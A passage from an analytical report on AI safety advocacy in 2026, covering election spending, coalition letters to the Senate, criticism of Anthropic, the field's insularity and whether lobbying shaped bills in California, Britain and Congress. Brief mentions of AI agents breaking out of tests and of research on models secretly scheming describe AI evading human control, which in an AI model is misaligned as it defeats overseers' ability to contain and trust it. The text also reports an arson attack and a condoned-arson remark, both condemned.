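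Winning candidates also don't always agree with the donors who backed them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. But a few members of Congress friendly to the industry can be enough to block or weaken a bill, because it usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and has to pass the House too.

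### What the adverts and accounts leave out

Voters mostly couldn't tell that these campaigns were about AI. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* found that the adverts usually avoided the subject their donors cared about. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 video campaigns. One of Leading the Future's committees praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", while a Texas advert called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Legislators therefore can't infer what voters think of AI from victories won with adverts like these.

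It can also be hard to tell whether the money mattered. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a Leading the Future committee spent $877,000 supporting his opponent. He described the loss to the Los Angeles Times in *'I got crushed'* (2026). The adverts may have widened the gap, but adverts rarely account for a 30-point margin.

Early in the campaign, the industry's side was more open about its donors. Leading the Future named everyone who gave to its super PACs. Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors, passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous people to its own super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. That criticism is more credible because Transformer's publisher gets most of its money from an AI safety donor. Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as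 its top AI policy issue, so a staffer could fairly ask why it doesn't name its own donors. By October, though, Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed its gifts to Public First Action but barred the group from using them to influence elections. Many people had assumed that Anthropic's first $20 million would pay for campaign adverts until Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction. By July, Anthropic had given $40 million on those terms (Anthropic, 2026).

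Even with this restriction, the gifts could increase election spending, because money given for one purpose can free up money for another. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. A company then gives it $10 million for education only. The nonprofit can use the gift for its planned education work and spend its own $20 million on elections, twice as much as before. If it had never planned to pay for education, the gift would add nothing to its election budget. To judge how much Anthropic's gifts helped candidates, a legislator would need to see Public First Action's budget from before it received them.

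### Sudden wealth from AI companies

Far more money may be coming. In his essay *The Flood*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht predicted that many employees of AI companies would become very rich when their employers went public, and that some would spend the money on politics. Leicht welcomed this but thought it could harm the cause the donors meant to help.

Only a few safety groups in Washington have the reputation and experienced staff to spend large sums on politics, so most of the money would go to them. Leicht thought those groups had already committed to a single strategy of fighting preemption and waiting for a better law. When two House members drafted a bill that combined national safety rules with preemption, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran adverts against one of them. A politician with a different idea for making AI safe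 might see those adverts and keep quiet. Opponents can also easily identify a small cluster of groups with similar donors and raise money against it.

Leicht also considered the case for concentrating the money. One well-funded campaign might find the right strategy and pursue it properly, and Democrats, who seem most likely to regulate AI, can't easily defy the unions and child-safety groups that oppose preemption. Leicht replied that extra money does little once politicians care about an issue, and cited the $19 million that failed to elect Bores.

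The events of 2026 support only part of this argument. In New York the industry spent first and the safety donors reacted, so concentrated safety money didn't start that fight. Leading the Future also faced the stronger backlash. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. But Lasher's speech is a warning for safety groups. If most of their money comes from people who own shares in Anthropic, more legislators may treat their technical claims as one company's lobbying.

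Leicht's remedy was to create many groups with different messages for different political camps. That could keep the cause from being identified with one party. But it would also make it harder for a legislator to judge how much independent support an idea has, since a conservative security group and a left-wing consumer group might have the same few donors without her knowing.

Some donors already give under their own names, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and gave to Public First's committees. If he warns a senator about a new model, she can look up his donation and decide whether it matters. She can't look up who gave the anonymous $5.5 million, and those donors might include someone she already relies on for advice about AI.

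## Allies, rivals and the standing of the field

A senator who can't tell which AI safety groups share a donor may learn more from an ally that was well known long before anyone lobbied about AI. Consumer Reports has tested household products since the 1930s, and congressional offices already know what it is. Consumer groups and unions also have members across the country, which most safety organisations lack. Ban and colleagues found that committees call on membership associations more once a bill exists. A conservative family group can get meetings in offices that would be wary of a research institute in Berkeley.

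Allies don't have to share a safety group's main fear. By April 2026, labour unions and a conservative think tank had joined safety groups in signing a declaration with headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that these new partners did not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

### The letter to Senate leaders

On 16 September 2026, eight days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the signatories, published the letter. About eight of the organisations work mainly on AI, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The others include Consumer Reports, the anti-corruption group Common Cause, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and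 Common Sense Media, which rates films and apps for parents.

The signatories asked for compulsory independent audits of advanced models and for binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies. They also wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. They did not ask for a pause, a ban on superintelligence, a new agency or rules on liability, and they did not say what the standards should require, which models the law should cover or who would do the auditing. Several signatories work largely on children's safety, but the letter mentions chatbot rules for children only as one of several other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". It does not mention jobs or data centres, the AI issues that voters feel most strongly about.

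The larger a coalition grows, the fewer demands all its partners will accept. Suppose each partner has a 90% chance of accepting any given demand, regardless of what the others think. A coalition of five would agree on about 59% of the demands, and a coalition of 20 on only 12%. Real partners agree more often than this, because groups with similar views seek each other out, but a safety group can still expect a coalition to drop its most ambitious ideas first.

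Surprisingly, the partners did write that the most advanced AI systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Common Cause and Consumer Reports made this claim themselves, whereas the politicians who signed ControlAI's British statement only had to agree that experts had said something like it. It probably helped that nothing the partners asked for depends on the claim, since someone who worries only about chatbots harming teenagers can also want independent audits.

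The demand about state laws was the most contentious. Some safety groups might accept a federal law that overrode state rules if it required strict enough audits, but a group that has promised its partners to protect state laws can't offer Congress that bargain without breaking up the coalition.

METR and Apollo Research did not sign, although Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn asked senators for compulsory evaluations two weeks later. Staying off joint letters makes sense for an evaluator. If it hasn't campaigned alongside a company's critics, the company is more likely to give it access and a sceptical senator is more likely to believe its results. ControlAI and PauseAI, which want much more than audits, did not sign either.

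### The Pro-Human Assembly

The day before the letter, the Future of Life Institute held a one-day event in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. The scheduled speakers included Senators Bernie Sanders, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. They also included Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, the economist Daron Acemoğlu and the presidents of two union bodies, the AFL-CIO and the American Federation of Teachers, according to Common Dreams (2026).

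Speakers at an assembly don't have to agree on a text, so they can ask for more than groups signing a coalition letter can. Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI until a new federal regulator was running, and for a complete ban on superintelligence. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, also wanted a ban, and the two had introduced a bill for one earlier that month. The institute gave demands for a ban a platform on Tuesday, then signed a letter on Wednesday that didn't call for one. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the letter described its requests as a minimum.

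The appearance of Bannon and Sanders on one programme is striking, but it does not commit anyone to vote a particular way. Blackburn was the only Republican among the six members of Congress whom Common Dreams named. Republican co-sponsors for a bill would be much better evidence that the coalition reaches both parties.

### Safety and ethics

Many researchers who study AI's harms don't want safety organisations to speak for them. Those in AI ethics work on problems such as biased decisions, unfair treatment of workers and unaccountable companies. The simplest definition of AI safety covers any work that aims to reduce harm from AI, including AI ethics. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found in *What Is AI Safety?* that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field.

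Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two groups of researchers are by looking at who writes papers together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group. If those authors had chosen their partners at random, the figure would have been about 50%, judging from the separate results for each group.

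The divide is real but less complete than it sounds. Roytburg and Miller describe these collaborations as between people who focus exclusively on one field, yet 51% of the authors in the network had used the vocabulary of both. They also warn that the connections between the fields are fragile, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking one side to the other. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86%, so most of this fragility comes from relying on a few prolific people, as any research network does.

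Ethics critics argue that warnings about extinction use up limited talent, money and public attention, so that people whom an automated system has wrongly denied a job or a loan have to wait until researchers have dealt with a danger that may never arrive. Safety researchers sometimes object that "justice" and "inclusion" are too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, responded to the charge that extinction warnings distract from immediate problems when he published the extinction statement in 2023. He said that governments and companies should confront the risk of extinction while dealing with immediate problems such as misinformation, according to Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat*. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed even though the statement might take attention from his own cause. He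 told Fortune (2023) that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might address one of these challenges in time.

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi support Hendrycks on public worry, but nobody seems to have measured whether grants or committee time have shifted. Both sides could benefit from some of the same laws. An auditor with a legal right to examine a model could test it for bias and for signs of deception, and a safety group that wants ethics researchers as allies could start by asking for both kinds of test.

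### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

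The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 initial signatories, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, three leaders of PauseAI groups and Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the British government's AI institute. Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the ideas behind AI safety, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Hendrycks as saying that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

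Some of the evidence is on the public record. In February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. In its investor filing, it described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reported. The Center's allegation that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI bills in California and New York is harder to judge, because Anthropic also supported SB 53, which California passed.

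Relations had been getting worse for some time. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode publicly listed his grievances with Anthropic, including its draft federal bill, which would have overridden parts of state law. Dario Amodei replied at length with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or favour, such as its clash with the Defense Department and its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, praised Amodei for answering and thought the company was better than its rivals but not good enough.

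*The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) points out that the statement attracted such a wide range of people partly because its wording was vague. "Self-serving regulation" can mean rules too weak to restrain Anthropic, which is the Center's complaint, or rules strict enough to hold back Anthropic's competitors, which is what Verdon fears. A senator who agreed with the statement would therefore not know whether to strengthen her bill or drop it.

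The same trade-off appears in earlier statements. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute got more than 1,000 people, including Prince Harry and a former US national security adviser, to sign a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public wanted it and scientists agreed that it was safe. One signatory, Stuart Russell, said this wasn't a ban "in the usual sense", according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

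| Document | Who signed | What they agreed on | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI scientists, company heads, other academics | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | Every question of policy |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientists, entrepreneurs, former officials, celebrities | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | Who decides when those conditions are met |
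| Letter to Senate leaders, September 2026 | 20 advocacy and research groups, five individuals | Binding standards, compulsory audits, no override of stronger state laws | What the standards require |
| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | Safety campaigners, ethics critics, accelerationists, academics | Anthropic is not safe and is trying to amass power | What anybody should do about it |

The Senate letter has the shortest and least glamorous list of names and is by far the most useful to someone drafting a bill.

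The November statement helps safety campaigners answer one accusation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, interpreted this as a claim that all discussion of AI safety was one company's commercial tactic. That claim is hard to sustain against campaigners who tried to spoil Anthropic's stock-market debut.

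Only part of the field has separated from Anthropic. Leaders of just three of the 20 organisations behind the September letter, or of their sister groups, were among the statement's early signatories. Hendrycks wrote that numerous safety groups had told him privately they agreed with the statement but couldn't sign without risking relationships or future funding. He didn't name them, so nobody can check how many there were or whether they meant it. Others may have disagreed with the statement. Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for openly available models, said Anthropic was seeking power, but he found the statement too strong.

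The groups that signed mostly don't need anything from Anthropic. METR, which had six people working inside the company, wasn't on the early list of signatories. Staying off that list was probably the right choice for an evaluator, whatever its staff thought. Campaigners also rely on Anthropic's employees for some of their best evidence. When the July letter on pacing AI research had 1,134 signatories, 533 of them worked at Anthropic. Advocates can quote those employees and condemn their employer without contradicting themselves, but they will have to explain the difference to a busy staffer.

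### How the field came to share its beliefs

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argued that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study threats to humanity's existence, had merged into one epistemic community around AI safety. They used the term more loosely than Haas did, to mean a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on their work to argue that this community's outlook drives much of today's research and policy.

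Researchers studying the AI safety field examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In their imagined example, a computer science student joins a reading group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and starts following the forums. She takes a job at an AI company because she wants to reduce the danger from AI, and in her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. Other members join universities and policy organisations, so a legislator may later hear much the same view from a company researcher, a professor and a think tank. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried sped up this process with large grants, until his exchange went bankrupt.

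A legislator should therefore discount agreement within the field, because ten people persuaded by the same essay provide little more evidence than one. But how people acquired a belief doesn't show that it is wrong. Climate scientists also read the same textbooks and recommend each other's students. It is more useful to ask whether people outside the group have had a proper chance to find its mistakes.

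Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety groups often haven't become trusted sources. Many safety researchers publish on the forum LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, which admits only people its existing members trust. Researchers, funders and AI company staff live close together, and some are friends or couples. Coefficient Giving, which also funds Transformer, had given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. One reason researchers avoid ordinary academic review is that it is slow. Hobbhahn said three months at the frontier of AI was like three years elsewhere.

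Transformer also cites a paper that compares studies of "scheming", in which AI models secretly pursue their own goals, with 1970s research on whether apes could learn language. The ape researchers badly wanted the apes to talk and read too much into the animals' behavior. The critics think a small group of safety researchers who already expect AI to go rogue could make the same error. The critics take the risk of scheming seriously and want better evidence for it.

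People inside the field have made similar complaints. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024. They most often named overly theoretical arguments and insularity as the community's mistakes. One expert, Richard Ngo, thought the field had relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals. He said an outsider would find it hard to tell its stated motives from a deliberate pursuit of power.

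### Proposed rules for research

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed a code of eight principles that journals, funders and laboratories could use to score safety research. He reasoned that safety researchers need stronger evidence than someone showing that a model can do a task, because they have to show that a failure won't happen even in rare cases. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time may still fail catastrophically. The code calls for independent checks and careful accounts of uncertainty, and offers four levels of disclosure for findings that are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full.

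In a pilot, Navaie read ten papers on making AI systems safe. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent check of its main claim, such as a replication or an outside audit. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he scored the papers alone and a paper reporting a result for the first time can hardly cite a replication of it. Checking whether anyone has replicated the results of three-year-old papers would be more informative. He is working on a study of at least 30 papers with a second reader.

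Navaie recognises that researchers have little reason to adopt such a code before their competitors do, because it takes time and exposes their mistakes. Legislators could help by routinely asking committee witnesses who else has checked their findings, which would give an advantage to groups that had arranged a check.

### Does the field need ordinary members?

The field is also socially narrow. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a March 2026 protest against the AI race in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. The article cites a survey in which women were more than twice as worried about AI as men, but few women work in AI safety.

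Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that persuasion alone would never match the industry's money, so safety advocates need allies who can pressure politicians. He said that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would attract hundreds of people who would not attend one about extinction. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, wants ordinary people to talk about AI in their own communities. The organisation Frame trains video creators for eight weeks to do something similar online.

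Anton Leicht objects that a movement about everything would drop the risk that mattered most to its founders. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both. McCoy replied that Congress will act on AI anyway, and that whoever has organised will decide what the law contains.

I think the September letter is some evidence against Leicht's fear, because 12 organisations with other priorities signed a text about existential risk and put their own causes second. But these are professional advocacy groups whose directors can agree on a compromise over email, which is not possible with a crowd that came to stop a data centre. Safety groups would do well to recruit organisations before individuals, though this leaves them dependent on other groups' members.

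### What the search for recognition rewards

Critics suspect that groups seeking official recognition will choose research that officials can use. Groups do have an incentive to do so, because a measurement of hacking ability fits into a government report more easily than a theory of how goals form inside a model. Navaie deliberately links his principles to American, European and international standards. But the best-documented pressure comes from AI companies and funders. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of publications "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". Hendrycks blamed Anthropic's leaders and associated funders for the popularity of research into models' inner workings.

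No study seems to have separated officials' influence from that of companies and donors. Roytburg and Miller have published their data, which such a study could use as a starting point. The number of conference papers on safety and ethics rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, and the British and American governments set up their AI institutes towards the end of that period. If official recognition matters, the share of papers reporting tests of dangerous abilities should have risen faster after 2023 among groups that work with governments than among those that don't.

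It is also unclear whether being cautious in public helps win recognition. Orpheus thought it did after visiting congressional offices in 2023, and Casar admitted at the assembly that he had sometimes held back for fear of sounding alarmist. Yet blunt people did well in 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used to struggle to get legislators' attention. Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that, around the time of Coxon's resignation, a meeting Soares had planned with one member of Congress drew about six, who came to ask questions. Reading Soares's book had convinced Casar of the danger.

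Companies seem to discourage candour more than legislators do. Mowshowitz wrote that current employees rarely give interviews about extinction, mostly because of their workplace culture but sometimes because they lack permission. Of the 1,134 early signatories of the July letter, 267 signed anonymously, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had both welcomed the letter. If Hendrycks is right about the groups that wouldn't sign his statement, nonprofits that want access or money from a company also hold back. A group that only wants a senator's attention has less to lose by being frank, at least while the subject is in the news.

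The field's link with the Democratic Party is easier to see. Most of the politicians at the assembly were on the left, and Mowshowitz reported that Democrats were especially keen to meet experts that autumn. In 2025 Sacks treated Anthropic's hiring of three former Biden officials as a sign that it opposed his agenda, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Distances Itself From Trump Administration*. Amodei said his company's mission had nothing to do with being "woke" or opposing it, but he had called Trump a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election. A politician who thinks Anthropic speaks for the AI safety field could easily assume that everyone else in it shares the company's politics.

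Republican senator Josh Hawley held the most important hearing of the year, and most Republican voters want more regulation. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a split on the right between technology investors who want to build faster and populists who distrust large corporations. The left is divided too. A former Biden official said that Silicon Valley regards effective altruists as almost as left-wing as Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks "they are the devil".

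The Democratic tilt may be a result of Trump's position rather than of the search for recognition. Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, so Democrats could attack him by taking up the issue, while Republicans who took it up had to defy their own president. If that is the main reason, the tilt should weaken or reverse under a Democratic president who is friendly to AI companies. Meanwhile, safety groups can limit the damage by bringing Republican offices the same facts they bring Democratic ones, and by choosing some partners that Republican offices already trust.

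### When someone on the same side turns violent

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years.

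PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". It had little choice, but a condemnation can't fully repair the damage. An opponent can connect the group with the attack in one sentence, while PauseAI has to explain that anyone can join a public server and that posting 34 messages there doesn't make someone staff. Its position would be stronger if it could also show that its moderators had rules for threatening messages and had enforced them before the attack.

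A little over two weeks after the Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement, clips surfaced of a podcast on which he had said that people would be right to respond to the AI race by setting fire to the companies' laboratories. The Center parted ways with him and said that such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the laboratories down.

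Transformer argued that groups shouldn't respond to violence by going quiet, because political organising gives angry people something lawful to do. It pointed out that climate campaigners had spent decades describing a threat to civilisation without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. One comparison can't settle the question, and many climate campaigners describe a slower danger than Coxon, who gave a deadline of 2030. But a group that tells people they may soon die has good reason to offer them a next step, such as a meeting to attend or a legislator to question.

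The Center's break with Sherman was temporary. In November his name appeared on its statement about Anthropic, along with those of PauseAI's leaders.

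## Whether access has changed laws

The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 wanted binding safety standards, compulsory audits and no override of stronger state laws. By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major AI safety proposals, all of which would leave stronger state laws alone. The coalition could claim some credit, but the proposals also came after AI agents had broken out of tests that summer and Democrats had won control of Congress in November, and some sponsors had worried about AI for years.

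### Three explanations for the same law

A legislator may support a law because a group persuaded her, in response to an event, or because she already wanted it, and these reasons can overlap. For example, an accident might convince her to act, and a group she met two years earlier might then give her a draft bill.

Matching text is the easiest evidence of a group's influence to check. If a passage from a group's draft appears in a bill, someone almost certainly copied it. An unusual phrase is better evidence than a general idea such as requiring an audit, which anybody might think of. But copied text shows only who wrote the passage. In Hall and Deardorff's theory, lobbyists do free work for legislators who already agree with them, so a group could write an entire bill without changing anyone's mind.

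Timing can rule out an explanation for a bill, since an incident in July can't have caused a draft that came out in June. It is much weaker evidence that an explanation is right, because in a busy year almost every bill follows some report, resignation or briefing.

The most convincing evidence would come from comparing legislators whom a group approached with similar ones whom it didn't. This is hard because groups tend to approach people who are likely to agree with them. A group could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which legislators to brief first, then checking whether they acted more often than those still waiting for a briefing. No AI safety group seems to have published such a test.

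### California's two bills

In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill by proposing it or helping a legislator write and promote it. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, had three sponsors: Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security Project Action, which works mainly on economic policy. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down.

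The bill the sponsors had advised on reached Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. Many opponents in the technology industry had also wanted to regulate how people use AI instead of the models. Newsom may have taken the argument from them, or he may have used it to explain a decision he had made for other reasons.

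He then asked three academics and policy experts to advise him: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. None of them came from an AI safety organisation, and Li had publicly opposed SB 1047.

Their report came out in June 2025, as Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* noted. They recommended that AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outsiders check companies' claims. Within weeks, Wiener announced he was expanding his new bill, SB 53, into "a broader effort to boost transparency", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Encode and Economic Security Project Action sponsored this bill too. Newsom signed it in September, and Project Liberty's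 *From veto to victory* (2025) even called it the AI safety law "that Big Tech supported".

The safety groups probably had more influence over whether California regulated advanced AI than over what the law required. Without SB 1047 to veto, Newsom would have had little reason to appoint a panel. But the panel's recommendations gave him a much milder version he could sign, SB 53. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones document that describes its precautions only in general terms.

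Some of what Newsom vetoed in SB 1047 later became law. In 2026 he signed SB 813, under which the state will designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. Neither law contains SB 1047's shutdown requirement (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

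The clearest case of copied text is in the Great American AI Act, a federal draft released in June 2026 by two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Bullock found that its drafters had taken some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53, which the California sponsors had helped to write. The drafters also borrowed from other sources, including an earlier bipartisan bill to give the federal AI testing centre a basis in law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would override state laws on AI development, including SB 53, for three years.

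### A kill switch in Westminster

ControlAI's British supporters have put its ideas before Parliament several times. lgonza credits ControlAI's campaign with two House of Lords debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. Such debates put a minister's reply on the record but do not change the law.

In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which he drafted with ControlAI's input. Seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of Plaid Cymru and one independent sponsored it with him. The amendment would have let ministers make regulations allowing them to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency (Sobel, 2026, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*). Ministers would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days and report every six months on possible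 causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI.

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, said the amendment would also help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligence in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. The amendment's text doesn't seem to cover that case. It defines an emergency as one in which an AI system has already helped to compromise a computer network, and it applies only to systems available to many people or to essential services, so it would exclude a dangerous model still in a company's laboratory.

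The Commons debated the bill on 16 June. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists NC12 in a group of nearly 20 proposed new clauses. The MPs who opened the debate spoke about their own clauses, on subjects such as retailers, elections and Chinese-made devices. MPs voted on three amendments, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and rejected the one on digital sovereignty by 255 votes to 77.

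NC12 had no government support. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reported that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed much the same powers in the Lords in September, so NC12 evidently didn't make it into the bill. The government resisted his amendment too, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

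A month later, on 19 October, the government proposed its own amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a new government clause from around the same time that would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

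ControlAI might see this as a partial success, but the stated purpose of the October amendment is closer to a different proposal from June, Amendment 6, which would have sent technical data on AI-related incidents to the AI Security Institute. Other events may also explain the government's change of mind. The Hugging Face break-in had happened in July, and the peer Lionel Tarassenko cited it when he proposed new powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Britain also had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose AI minister attends cabinet, and a different department had taken over the bill.

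ControlAI wrote the bill to ban superintelligence that Sobel introduced in September. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the bill, and the government replied that this was not the right approach. That is a lot of support for a ban, given that ControlAI had 93 supporters in the two Houses in May for a statement that asked for much less. But a bill from an MP outside the government rarely becomes law without the government's help.

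### Counting ministers' meetings

Ministers decide which amendments the government accepts, and they meet AI companies far more often than campaigners. lgonza and a co-author examined the official records of ministers' meetings from October 2024 to the end of 2025. At the technology department, which the government has since abolished, ministers held 314 meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, about five a week. The pair calculated that ministers there heard 8.7 industry voices for every non-industry voice. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings. All non-industry voices together had 28, and ControlAI had none.

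These figures don't quite match, because 314 divided by 28 is about 11, not 8.7. The paper may count meetings in one place and organisations in another. Either way, the imbalance is large. The paper, whose authors have ties to ControlAI, lists several limits. The records leave out informal contact and meetings with MPs and ministers' political advisers. ControlAI also concentrates on Parliament, while companies concentrate on ministers. Ministers may also meet companies simply as part of their job.

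A count of meetings also treats them all alike. A company that comes to discuss where to build a data centre adds one to the industry's total, even if nobody mentions safety. The ratio would be more useful if meetings about regulation were counted separately from those about investment. The British government has been slow to deliver the binding AI rules it promised, as one would expect if the industry meetings had persuaded ministers. But the ministers' own desire for investment might explain both the delay and the meetings. In October 2026 the same government sought new powers over AI companies, so the companies' access evidently didn't give them a veto.

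### The proposals before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Republican Celeste Maloy | Democrat Adam Schiff | Democrat Lori Trahan |
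| What a developer must do | Meet safety standards set by the government | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Undergo evaluation, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the September coalition asked for. It also goes further, by letting the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve or what resources go into developing them. But it is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

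Finding the idea in a bill can't show whom the sponsors listened to, because several people had asked for similar things. Witnesses at the September hearing had asked for embedded testers and for less computing power for automated AI research. AI company employees had already called for ways to control the pace of progress in July, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown in September. Schiff had written that independent monitors inside companies were among the most promising suggestions.

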